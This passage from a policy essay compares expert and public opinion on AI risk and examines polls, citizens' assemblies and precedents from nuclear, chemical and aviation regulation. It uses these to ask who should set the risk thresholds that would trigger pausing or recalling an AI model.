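Kahan, Slovic and two colleagues accused Sunstein in *Fear of Democracy* (2006) of treating people's cultural commitments as mistakes. Sunstein had a good reply to part of this in *Misfearing* (2006). He argued that culture may explain why someone holds a false belief about a danger, but it does not make the belief any less false. If a community opposes a vaccine because it wrongly believes the vaccine causes infertility, an official should respect the community's concern for its children and still correct the claim.

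Neither factual error nor differing values fully explains why experts and publics disagree. If error were the only cause, better-informed people would converge, and in Kahan's survey they did not. Values alone cannot explain why Americans, in a 1978 study by Slovic's own group, thought accidents killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about 15 times as many. The argument from misdirected spending is also weaker than it seems, because Tengs and Graham showed that the money was badly distributed but not that public fear was the cause. Lobbying and old statutes could have had the same effect.

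Sunstein's argument is much weaker for new dangers than for familiar ones such as driving, where good records show who is wrong. Without such records, calling the public's judgement an error assumes that the expert is right, which the expert would still have to prove.

### The gap over AI

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 US adults with 1,013 authors and presenters from AI conferences. Both groups answered in the second half of 2024, so the results predate the pauses and recalls of 2026. Among the experts, 56 percent expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of the public.

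The size of this gap depends on who represents the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5 percent of experts and 42 percent of the public answered a similar question positively in April and May 2026. Opinion may have become more positive by then, but the institute's public panel also consists largely of people who were especially engaged in earlier research.

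More specific questions give a better idea of what the two groups disagree about:

| Question | Experts | Public | Survey | Mostly about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will AI lead to fewer jobs within 20 years? | 39% yes | 64% yes | McClain and colleagues | Facts |
| How likely is an AI event that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050? | Median 62% | Median 35% | Forecasting Research Institute | Facts |
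| Will AI make people worse at forming relationships? | 68.4% yes | 66.7% yes | Forecasting Research Institute | Facts |
| Are you highly concerned about losing human connection? | 37% yes | 57% yes | McClain and colleagues | What counts as harm |
| Will AI benefit you personally more than it harms you? | 76% yes | 24% yes | McClain and colleagues | Facts and fairness |
| Do you lack confidence in companies to use AI responsibly? | 55% yes | 59% yes | McClain and colleagues | Trust |

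Where experts and the public disagree about facts, neither group is consistently more worried. The public expects more job losses overall than experts do, but only 33 percent of the public expects fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 62 percent of experts. The public also seems less worried about a major accident or attack. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, put the chance of one at 70 percent, even higher than the experts did, which is some evidence that the public's estimate is too low. An official who dismissed public concern as exaggerated fear would be wrong about this risk.

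Experts and the public make almost the same forecast about how AI will affect relationships, yet far more of the public is highly concerned. The comparison is rough because the forecasts and the concerns come from different surveys two years apart. But it suggests that many people mind the predicted loss more than experts do, and better forecasts would not remove that difference.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compares how 119 academic AI experts and 1,100 German adults rated 71 possible developments, such as AI creating many jobs or regarding humans as a threat. Each participant rated 15 of them. On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts rated the risk at 19.3 on average and the public at 34.7. The experts gave higher average ratings for benefit (15.3, against −5.2 for the public) and for overall value (−4.0,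 against −19.7).

Brauner and colleagues then calculated how each group's overall judgement depended on its ratings. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk for the experts, but only about twice as much for the public. This looks like a difference in values, and it may matter for a particular product, but it explains almost none of the average gap. The experts' formula was roughly:

value = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

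With the public's average ratings, it gives −20.1, almost exactly the public's actual score. So the experts would have been just as negative if they had rated the risks and benefits as the public did.

Better information alone may not close the gap between experts and the public. In the analysis, "risk" meant risk to the respondent personally, and how useful something is depends on what a person wants. An AI researcher may correctly expect to gain from AI while an office worker correctly expects to lose. They can agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the researcher's gain justifies the office worker's loss.

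Experts also disagree among themselves. Among the experts surveyed by McClain and colleagues, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure was 56 percent, which implies that about three-quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 50 percent, still far above the public's 17. Well-known scientists may also be unrepresentative of their field. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), partly because a few powerful voices dominate the public debate.

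Experts differ more from one another in their trust than they do from the public. Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), a chapter of the same US study, reports that 60 percent of university experts lacked confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, against 39 percent of experts in business. As with the toxicologists, the employer seems to matter, although people may also choose employers they already trust. Party made almost no difference among the public, with 60 percent of Republicans and 59 percent of Democrats lacking confidence in companies.

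Most people in both groups also had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively (53 percent of experts and 62 percent of the public), even though majorities of both worried more about too little regulation than too much. None of these questions were about pausing or recalling a particular model, and polls on slowing AI address that more directly. Still, a developer that responds to this distrust with more of its own test results is unlikely to persuade many people in either group, and a government that took over the testing would face similar doubts.

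## Finding out what the public values

Officials can quickly check polls to see whether people would support pausing a model. Polls show how many people are worried, but they rarely show what people would give up to be safer, or whether they would change their minds after hearing from someone who needs the model. Officials can learn this through other methods, but those take longer or reach fewer people.

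| Method | What people do | What a decision-maker can learn | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poll | Answer fixed questions in a few minutes | How common a view is, and in which groups | What people would think if they knew the costs |
| Trade-off survey | Choose between plans that differ in several ways | How much of one thing people would give up for another | Anything the designers left out of the plans |
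| Public consultation | Send in comments, or rank other people's | Harms and arguments that officials had missed | How common the views are, if participants choose themselves |
| Citizens' assembly | Hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations | What a cross-section of people can agree on, and why | What most people think now |
| Deliberative poll | Answer the same questions before and after a discussion | Which opinions change with information | A joint recommendation |

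### What "too fast" means

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast. In an autumn 2026 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64 percent said so, while 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Most held this view before leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 percent in February, and YouGov (2026) found 71 percent in early May.

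The answer choices in a poll affect its smaller figures. Pew let people say they were not sure, and 16 percent did, while only 2 percent said AI was advancing too slowly. AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent, so some people who chose "too slow" or "about right" may have had no firm opinion.

People who answer "too fast" are judging AI as a whole, and their concerns differ, so even a large majority for that answer isn't a request to pause a particular model. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, told the Associated Press he worried that self-driving trucks would take his job. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher, feared for children but regularly used AI to prepare assignments. If a developer paused a model because it could break into computer networks, that would address neither worry, and Stewart might have to wait for a better tool.

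People also distinguish between slowing AI and stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, in which very few wanted to stop AI completely and the general preference was to slow it down. Academic surveys measure these attitudes separately. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) offered "slow down" and "indefinite pause" as separate answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) used one scale for support for slowing AI and another for support for banning advanced AI. The slowdown scale also included a statement against slowing, which helps to identify respondents who agree with everything.

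In a poll for the news site Politico from 13 to 15 September, the London firm Public First asked 2,064 US adults directly about a pause. According to the paraphrase in TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, they could say that AI was already good enough and its development should pause to reduce the risks, or that development should continue because advanced AI could bring large benefits. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 48 percent favored a pause, 31 percent favored continuing and 22 percent did not know.

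Even this question was about AI development in general and did not specify how long the pause would last. It also combined two opinions, so someone who feared the next model but thought today's AI was nowhere near good enough could not choose the pause without also agreeing that AI was good enough.

### What happens when the question mentions China, benefits or jobs

Pollsters often ask people to choose between caution and something else. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports two such questions from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September 2026. Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters a similar question in December 2025, and The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) describes another from the Axios Harris poll. The fourth column below leaves out people who did not take a side.

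| The choice | For caution | For the alternative | Caution's share of those who chose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting AI right, or rushing and risking mistakes | 77% | 23% | 77% | The Daily Beast |
| Careful development, or rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% | About 80% | Fox News |
| Safe and responsible development, or staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% | 23% | 76% | The Straits Times |
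| A slowdown would be good, or bad | 55% | 13% | 81% | The Straits Times |
| A pause to reduce risks, or continuing for large benefits | 48% | 31% | 61% | The Blaze |

Mentioning China or foreign competition makes little difference in these polls. The share for caution is clearly lower only in the last row, where the cautious answer was a pause and the alternative was large benefits. Either or both of these changes could explain the drop, and so could the polls' different samples. To find out, a pollster would have to give the different wordings to random halves of the same sample.

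Most Americans in the CBS News poll also thought the United States needed to develop AI faster than China. People can want both safety and a lead, and asking about each separately does not show which they would give up. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

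National averages also hide differences between groups. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) reports that in the Public First survey, 44 percent of Donald Trump's voters supported a pause and 40 percent preferred to continue. Nearly half of them thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.

Most people in the CBS poll also expected AI to lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. But none of the choices in the table specified that a treatment would arrive later, so they cannot show whether people would accept a pause that delayed a cancer drug by six months.

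Concern about job losses seems to make people more cautious about AI. CBS found that respondents who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about its other effects. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children mobilised them most, and warnings about existential risk least. The paper aimed to build public pressure for AI safety policies, so it measured which arguments persuade people, which may differ from what they value most.

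### How worried people are, and how much it matters to them

In an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October 2026, 33 percent of Americans saw a high risk of AI leading to human extinction. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers (73 percent), eliminating many jobs (65 percent) and leaving people unable to make their own decisions without it (62 percent), according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

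The share of people counted as worried about extinction depends on the answer scale and where the cutoff is set. In the Public First survey, 17 percent of Americans thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. A campaigner could report 17, 37 or 63 percent from the same answers. "High risk" may also mean a 5 percent chance to one person and a 50 percent chance to another. Asking for a number avoids that problem but creates others. The 2024 academic survey used a slider from 0 to 100 percent that started at zero, which could have pulled answers down.

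Many people who expect a disaster do not treat AI as a political priority. In a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI among their top two issues (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). In a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, half thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came last of 13 issues they cared about (Gold 2026, *The public wants a say in AI development*).

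I think these voters probably do care about the issue, even though they rank it low. A tenant whose two main complaints are rent and noise may still want the landlord to keep the fire escape clear. But because the issue is a low priority, politicians can probably ignore the majority with little political risk. The low ranking may also mean that people have not thought much about the subject, so their answers could easily change. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by a campaign group, found that just under half correctly judged whether AI can deceive people.

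### Evidence from other countries

Public First put its pause question to more than 2,000 people in each of six countries. Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global* reports that support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in the United Kingdom, with the United States, Canada, France and Spain in between. Between 30 and 40 percent in each country wanted development to continue. Digi24 describes this as a majority for a pause, but even the highest figure was only a bare majority. In several of the countries, most people would accept falling behind others in exchange for a safer approach.

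A larger survey, on who gains and who loses, covered 24,493 people in nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. Social Europe (2026) dates it to spring 2024 in one place and to 2024–2025 in another, both before the AI incidents and warnings of 2026. Support for an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI ranged from about 60 percent in Italy and South Korea to more than 80 percent in the United Kingdom.

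The survey then asked how strictly governments should regulate workplace AI that costs people their jobs, in three situations:

- firms make no extra profit from it
- firms make higher profits
- new jobs appear as well

Support for strict rules was highest when firms made no extra profit, somewhat lower when profits rose, and lowest when there were new jobs. People apparently objected most to losses that benefited no one, and gains for shareholders reassured them less than gains for workers did. The situation mattered at least as much as whether respondents were on the left or the right.

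Support for strict regulation also tended to be lower in Denmark, Norway and South Korea. Social Europe suggests that people tolerate more job risk where unemployment insurance is generous. This is plausible, but a comparison of 11 countries can't prove it because they differ in too many other ways. If it is right, the level of AI risk a country accepts depends partly on what happens to people who lose their jobs, and a government could change that level without changing the technology.

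### What risk people would accept

None of these results measures how much people value safety. Researchers can estimate that with a conjoint experiment, a survey in which people repeatedly choose between two plans whose features vary at random. Suppose people choose a plan 58 percent of the time when it aims at safety and 42 percent when it aims at innovation, a difference of 16 points. If each year of delay to new medicines makes people 8 points less likely to choose a plan, the safety aim is worth about two years of delay to the average respondent.

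*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in seven countries. Each person compared nine pairs of proposals, three each about the workplace, policing and warfare. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology firms would regulate, and whether the rules would be national or international. People generally preferred safety to innovation and public to private regulation. But the proposals did not specify any delay, cost or probability of harm, so the experiment cannot show how much delay or cost people would accept for a given reduction in risk.

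Surveys asking what probability of an AI catastrophe people would accept are hard to find, as are trade-off experiments about pausing a model. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that society has to agree on an acceptable balance of risk and benefit before anyone can say how safe is safe enough, and that current efforts to govern AI largely lack this discussion.

Economists can try to infer what the public values from other decisions. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the value that US policymakers place on a life, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of the country's economic output per head. The paper also estimates that during the Covid-19 pandemic the United States gave up about 4 percent of its output to address a mortality risk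 of roughly 0.3 percent. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk would be worth about 13 percent of output, less than a seventh of what the $10 million figure implies.

The two calculations differ so much partly because they measure different things. The sacrifice during the pandemic did not remove the whole risk, and it was not necessarily the most that people would have given up. Both calculations treat a catastrophe as a collection of individual deaths, although many people would consider the end of humanity worse than that. They are useful for judging whether a proposed safety budget is absurdly large or small, but they cannot replace asking people what they value.

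A survey that did ask would need to offer concrete choices, because people often neglect probabilities, as the students in the electric-shock experiment did. A researcher might ask whether a developer should release a model now, with a 10 in 1,000 chance of a disaster the survey describes, or in six months, with a 5 in 1,000 chance. By varying the delay and the risk, she could find out when people stop thinking the wait is worthwhile.

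### How deliberation works

Most people have never had to think about such a choice. A citizens' assembly gives a small group the time and information to do so, usually in four steps:

1. **Selection by lot.** Organisers invite thousands of people at random. From those who accept, they draw a group that matches the population in age, sex, education and region. For AI they could also match it on opinion, so that about 63 percent of the members begin by thinking that AI is advancing too quickly. Pay and childcare help people who could not otherwise come.
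2. **Balanced evidence.** Advisers from opposing sides check the briefing and propose witnesses. If the subject were a recall, members might hear from the tester who found the fault and from a blind user who relies on the model.
3. **Facilitation.** Members discuss the evidence in small groups. A facilitator makes sure that everyone speaks and that no one dominates.
4. **Recommendation.** Members draft proposals and vote on them. They publish their reasons, including those of the minority.

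A deliberative poll has the same first three steps but ends with a questionnaire that members also answered at the start. Organisers can compare the changes in members' answers with those in a similar group that did not take part.

Choosing participants by lot matters because people who volunteer for a discussion can be very unusual. Even before the talk began, the Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares surveyed gave a median estimate ten times as high as AI researchers' in 2023. Critics also complained that the people who came to the open meetings in GM Nation, Britain's 2003 debate on genetically modified crops, were unrepresentative.

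### What AI exercises have found, and who acted on them

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes a consultation on large language models, with OpenAI as the intended audience. Over two weeks in June 2023, 1,000 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, income and region ranked statements about making AI safe by picking the more important of two at a time. They could also add their own statements. Their top-ranked statement was a warning against relying too much on something people don't understand. Participants ranked oversight, understanding and governance above every specific kind of risk, and worries about overbearing regulation last. Two calls to check for harm after a model's release ranked 22nd and 33rd out of 136 statements.

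Six participants later met OpenAI. One feared that AI would eventually make better decisions than people, and that everyone would come to rely on it and lose control of their lives. "Maybe it is better, but it also scares me a lot," the participant said. More accurate models would increase this worry.

The consultation is weaker evidence of what the public thinks about pausing AI systems. Participants could demand regulation without giving anything up, and few people would vote against a statement that AI should help people and not hurt them. A written comment from a visually impaired person comes closer to the trade-off involved in a pause, because this person depended heavily on AI but wanted companies to develop it responsibly.

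OpenAI had agreed to attend the meeting, consider the findings and respond to them, which it could do without changing any decision. Later in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the result and later added one principle, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its Claude models. The same year, Meta and Stanford University held a deliberative poll on chatbots with more than 1,500 people from four countries. Neither Anthropic's exercise nor Meta's was about when a developer should pause or recall a model.

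### Can organisers or lobbyists decide the result?

Critics of deliberation say that organisers get the answer they want by choosing the question. The 2023 consultation partly supports this. Its organisers wrote 92 of the 136 statements, although participants wrote all of the top five. More seriously, the organisers removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humankind "should not be dabbling in AI AT ALL". That made sense for a project about testing language models, but in a consultation on a pause it would exclude one of the main positions. An assembly can guard against this by letting members change the question and call their own witnesses.

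An assembly of 100 people is too small to measure national opinion precisely, since its margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, but it can still bring in a wide range of experience. If 5 percent of the population depends on a certain kind of AI model, a random group of 100 has less than a 1 percent chance of including none of them. For a random group of six, the number that met OpenAI, that chance would be 74 percent.

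A small group can also reach a conclusion that the wider public accepts. In 2017 an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended legalising abortion, and 66 percent of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban in a referendum the next year. One success doesn't show that this usually happens. Governments can also ignore a recommendation. France's president promised to pass on the proposals of a 2019–2020 climate assembly "without filter", but his government then weakened or dropped many of them.

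Lobbyists cannot easily win over an assembly's members in advance, because nobody knows who will be chosen, but they can pressure whoever writes the briefing and the government that receives the recommendation. Interest groups also pay for polls. The survey in Gold's article was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a politician whom the AI industry had opposed. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reported a poll that year, commissioned by a think tank that favours caution, in which 72 percent wanted slower development and 8 percent wanted it faster. But sponsors' influence can't explain the public's general unease about speed, because Pew Research Center, which was not campaigning for either side, found a larger share saying "too quickly" than Bores's poll did.

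Slowness is harder to overcome. The 2023 consultation collected its votes in two weeks, but its report did not appear until October, about four months later. A developer that finds a dangerous fault cannot wait that long to switch off a model. An assembly could still settle some questions in advance, such as how long a hospital may keep using a faulty model while it looks for a replacement.

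## Setting the level of risk that triggers action

Most people want more caution, but to decide whether a test result is bad enough to stop a release, an engineer needs a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which a system may not go ahead. Regulators of nuclear power, chemical plants and aircraft wrote such thresholds decades ago. They mostly started from risks that people already lived with, then argued about how much stricter to be.

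### Britain's tolerability limits

Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, reported in 1986 that people had too little information to understand how Britain regulated nuclear safety. He wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates dangerous work, to publish the risks it considered tolerable, so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE did so in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). The commission that oversaw HSE published the comments it received, a second public inquiry examined the document, and HSE revised it in 1992.

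HSE found that about 1 in 1,000 a year was the highest risk of death that large groups of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots faced a higher risk. HSE made this the limit for workers and set the limit for the public at 1 in 10,000 a year, roughly the average risk of dying in traffic. It thought paying for further improvements would be unreasonable once the risk had fallen to 1 in a million a year, about the risk of being electrocuted at home.

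Michael Barnes, who led the second inquiry, which examined a proposed new station at Hinkley Point, wanted to limit the risk to the public to 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large plant but adopted Barnes's figure as the benchmark for new nuclear stations, which it said could broadly meet it. Public scrutiny therefore made the standard for new stations ten times stricter, although it helped that the industry could meet it. HSE left Parliament and the public to weigh these risks against the benefits of nuclear power.

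HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) extended the scheme to other hazards at work. Above the upper limit, an activity has to stop or become safer, whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it. Between the limits, the risk is tolerable only if the operator has reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable. Under a 1949 court ruling, this means the operator may refuse a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

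Suppose a guard rail would prevent one death over its lifetime. HSE valued preventing a death at about £1 million in 2001, so an operator could not refuse a rail costing £1.2 million, but probably could refuse one costing £50 million. HSE set no fixed ratio of cost to benefit for the cases in between, and it did not consider whether the operator could afford the precaution. It doubled the value for deaths from cancer, because it believed people would pay more to avoid them, and planned research to check this.

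The upper limits rarely decide a case. In 1999–2000 the death rate in construction was about 1 in 21,000, far below the limit for workers. The public's risk from gas was even lower, at about 1 in 1.5 million a year, yet HSE took action against landlords who endangered their tenants by skipping cheap safety checks. Adventure centres for young people also had few deaths, but after a public consultation the government introduced licensing, which it normally reserved for activities such as making explosives or running nuclear plants. People cared about who was at risk and who was responsible for protecting them, which an average death rate doesn't show.

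### Accidents with many deaths

A plant can pose a small risk to each neighbour even if a single accident there could kill hundreds of them. HSE therefore has a separate criterion for large accidents. It treats the risk as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at a major industrial site exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

This number comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where people lived close to several hazardous installations. HSE studied the danger, safety improvements followed, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the remaining risk just tolerable. Regulators then turned the ministers' decision about one risk to one community into a general criterion. The number has some democratic support because elected politicians made that decision, but this doesn't show that the islanders agreed.

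The figure has also been described in two ways. In 1992 HSE described the Canvey risk as a 1 in 5,000 chance of an accident that could cause more than 1,500 casualties. This may be compatible with the other description, since casualties can include the injured, but anyone who uses the figure for AI should check which accident it describes.

HSE is stricter about proposed housing. It advises against most new housing near a chemical plant if residents' risk of death would exceed 1 in 100,000 a year, because refusing permission costs less than making existing homes safer. By the same reasoning, a developer could pause an unreleased model at a lower level of risk than would justify recalling one that hospitals already use.

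### American reactors and aircraft

After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, expert advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) drafted numerical safety goals. According to the NRC's history of the policy, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, setting the criteria was mainly a social and political task. The advisers compared nuclear power with coal, its main competitor. They estimated that pollution from a coal plant would kill 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, and proposed a maximum of 10 delayed cancer deaths for nuclear power, with a goal of fewer than two.

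The advisers also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people quickly, using a coefficient of 1.2. Such a coefficient is usually applied as an exponent, in which case one accident with 1,000 deaths counts as much as about 4,000 separate deaths. This weighting is a value judgement that few readers of the final estimate would notice.

The commission published a first version of its goals in 1983, evaluated them for two years and adopted the final version in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. The limit for cancer is also 0.1 percent of the risk from other causes. With about 5 accidental deaths a year per 10,000 Americans, the first goal equals a risk of 1 in 2 million a year. The commission held workshops and took public comments, and many in the industry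 argued for 1 percent instead. The goals were not a regulation, but the NRC drew on them in deciding whether to require improvements to existing plants.

The American figure is 200 times lower than Britain's 1 in 10,000, but it is a target, whereas Britain's is a maximum. Countries can also choose different numbers for the same event. According to Behrens and Özcan, France accepts a 1 in 100,000 chance of reactor failure a year, while the United States accepts 1 in 10,000.

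The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for engineers set a limit of one in a billion per flight hour on the probability of each failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Regulators started from a record of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of these to faults in aircraft systems, which gave a risk of one in 10 million per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided this risk equally among them.

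This calculation does not depend on what passengers would accept. Like Starr's method, it treats the accident record of the time as an acceptable baseline. It would also be hard to apply to AI, because nobody can list the 100 ways in which a general-purpose model might cause a catastrophe.

### Risk and capability thresholds for AI

AI developers have mostly set capability thresholds, which are defined by what a model can do, because capabilities are easier to test than risks. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argued that developers should first decide how much risk is acceptable and then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that level.

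Suppose a government decides that a model may add no more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. If ten groups attempt one each year, the model may raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 2,000. Testers can't measure such a small change directly, but they can identify the laboratory problems that usually defeat such groups and set the capability threshold at the point where a model reliably solves them. If they overlook another route to an attack, a model can stay below the threshold and still exceed the acceptable risk.

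According to Koessler and colleagues, starting with risk connects a company's decisions to what society cares about, helps it spend consistently on different dangers, and makes it harder to declare a risk acceptable after learning how large it is. It also avoids committing the company to particular safeguards too early. Their main worry is that AI risk estimates are very unreliable, and that a company facing a numerical limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. They also count the difficult value judgements that risk thresholds require as a disadvantage, but a developer who chooses a capability threshold makes the same judgements less visibly.

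Koessler and colleagues conclude that risk thresholds should help to set capability thresholds, that developers should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, and that neither should decide a case automatically. They want companies to start experimenting with risk thresholds, but think regulators have the best claim to set them eventually. They would use a third measure, the amount of training computation, only to select models for closer examination. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for this purpose.

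An OECD article, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, summarises a discussion between AI, nuclear and aviation specialists at the AI Action Summit. Some doubted that AI could have limits as precise as those for nuclear power and aviation, because AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few recorded incidents. Others objected that nuclear power was also new when people began discussing its thresholds.

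The objection is fair, but reactor engineers could at least test pumps and valves and combine their failure rates. They trusted software much less. In 1992 HSE thought 1 failure in 10,000 uses was the lowest rate anyone could justifiably claim for reactor safety software, because nobody could test every combination of inputs. A language model accepts far more possible inputs than that software did. To show with 95 percent confidence that a model fails less than once in a million uses, testers would need about 3 million trials without a failure. Even that result would not cover attacks, because attackers do not choose their inputs at random.

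### Who draws the line for AI

Experts broadly agree that AI companies should not set thresholds alone. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts to respond to 98 statements, and 166 took part. Their study, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, by the OECD and researchers in Oxford and elsewhere, also included a public consultation. Participants generally wanted several groups to set the thresholds and outsiders to be able to verify them. Most thought a company should announce publicly when it had crossed a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do.

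The experts were also divided on how to justify a threshold. Judging by the order in which the paper charts the answers, basing risk thresholds on people's preferences had the least support of nine options, behind expert opinion, cost-benefit analysis and comparisons with other industries. The public also came last of six groups that might contribute to setting thresholds. These rankings came from experts, who may underrate contributions from people unlike themselves. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea, so its questions may have implied that they were.

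The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, largely lets developers choose the level of risk that triggers action. A developer that signs the safety chapter defines measurable levels for each major risk, based at least partly on what the model can do. It adds a safety margin and explains how it will judge whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer must act before proceeding, for example by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Like HSE's scheme, the code requires an explicit judgement about acceptability, but developers write the criteria themselves, while HSE publishes the criteria that British plant operators must satisfy.

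In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, object to companies setting their own risk thresholds. They describe Google's report that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Google had chosen the level, judged that the model had reached it, and decided how to respond. The researchers want governments, universities and civil society to help set thresholds, with enough margin to allow for errors in testing.

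Newman and colleagues propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxicity
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

The list is broader than those of most companies, which concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy. It includes job losses and other harms that worry the public more than extinction does. But the harms on the list need different kinds of threshold. A company can refuse to release any model that gives real help with a nerve agent, whereas if it refused to release any model that ever discriminated, it would release none. It therefore has to decide how much discrimination is too much, and compared with what.

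In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and AI safety organisations of lowering established safety standards, especially for military uses. They say these groups cite a race with China and speculative existential risks to justify rapid adoption, and use terms such as "safety case" without the strict methods behind them. Khlaaf and Myers West also cite Starr's view that technical experts in a democracy should measure risks, and that letting them make the decision as well is a sign of autocracy.

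The charge of lowering safety limits is strongest where a limit already exists. If a weapons system must meet a certain failure limit, adding a language model is no reason to relax it. Khlaaf and West also reject the argument that AI only needs to match the average human, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. The charge is weaker for a general chatbot, which had no earlier limit to lower. Companies have set limits for chatbots where legislatures had not, so the complaint there is about who should have set them.

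### A worked example with invented numbers

A threshold for pausing should depend on what the pause costs and how much good it does. Suppose a developer finds a fault in a new model and considers delaying its release. Let p be the chance that releasing the model now leads to a disaster, r the share of that chance that the pause would remove, H the harm from the disaster, and C the cost of pausing. On average, the pause is worthwhile if:

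p × r × H > C

All the numbers here are invented. The disaster would cost $1 trillion, the pause would halve its probability, and pausing would cost $3 billion. The break-even probability is:

p = C ÷ (r × H) = 3 billion ÷ (0.5 × 1 trillion) = 0.6 percent

The developer should pause only if the probability of harm is above 0.6 percent. But this threshold counts a dollar of harm to strangers the same as a dollar of the company's lost sales. If the public thinks harm to people who never agreed to the risk should count three times as much, the break-even probability falls to 0.2 percent. A rule that the developer must pause unless pausing costs more than three times its expected benefit would give the same result, so Britain's test of gross disproportion has the same effect as giving safety extra weight.

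A weight of three would not be unusual. HSE gave cancer deaths twice the weight of other deaths and set a risk limit for the public ten times stricter than the one for workers, though workers are also paid for their risk. With a weight of ten, the break-even probability would be 0.06 percent.

Whether the estimate or the weight matters more depends on where the experts' answers lie:

| Experts' estimates of p | Harm counted once | Imposed harm counted three times | What decides the matter |
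|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1% | Release | Release | Neither |
| 0.3 to 0.5% | Release | Pause | The weight |
| 0.1 to 10% | Depends on the expert | Depends on the expert | Mostly the estimate |
| 1 to 10% | Pause | Pause | Neither |

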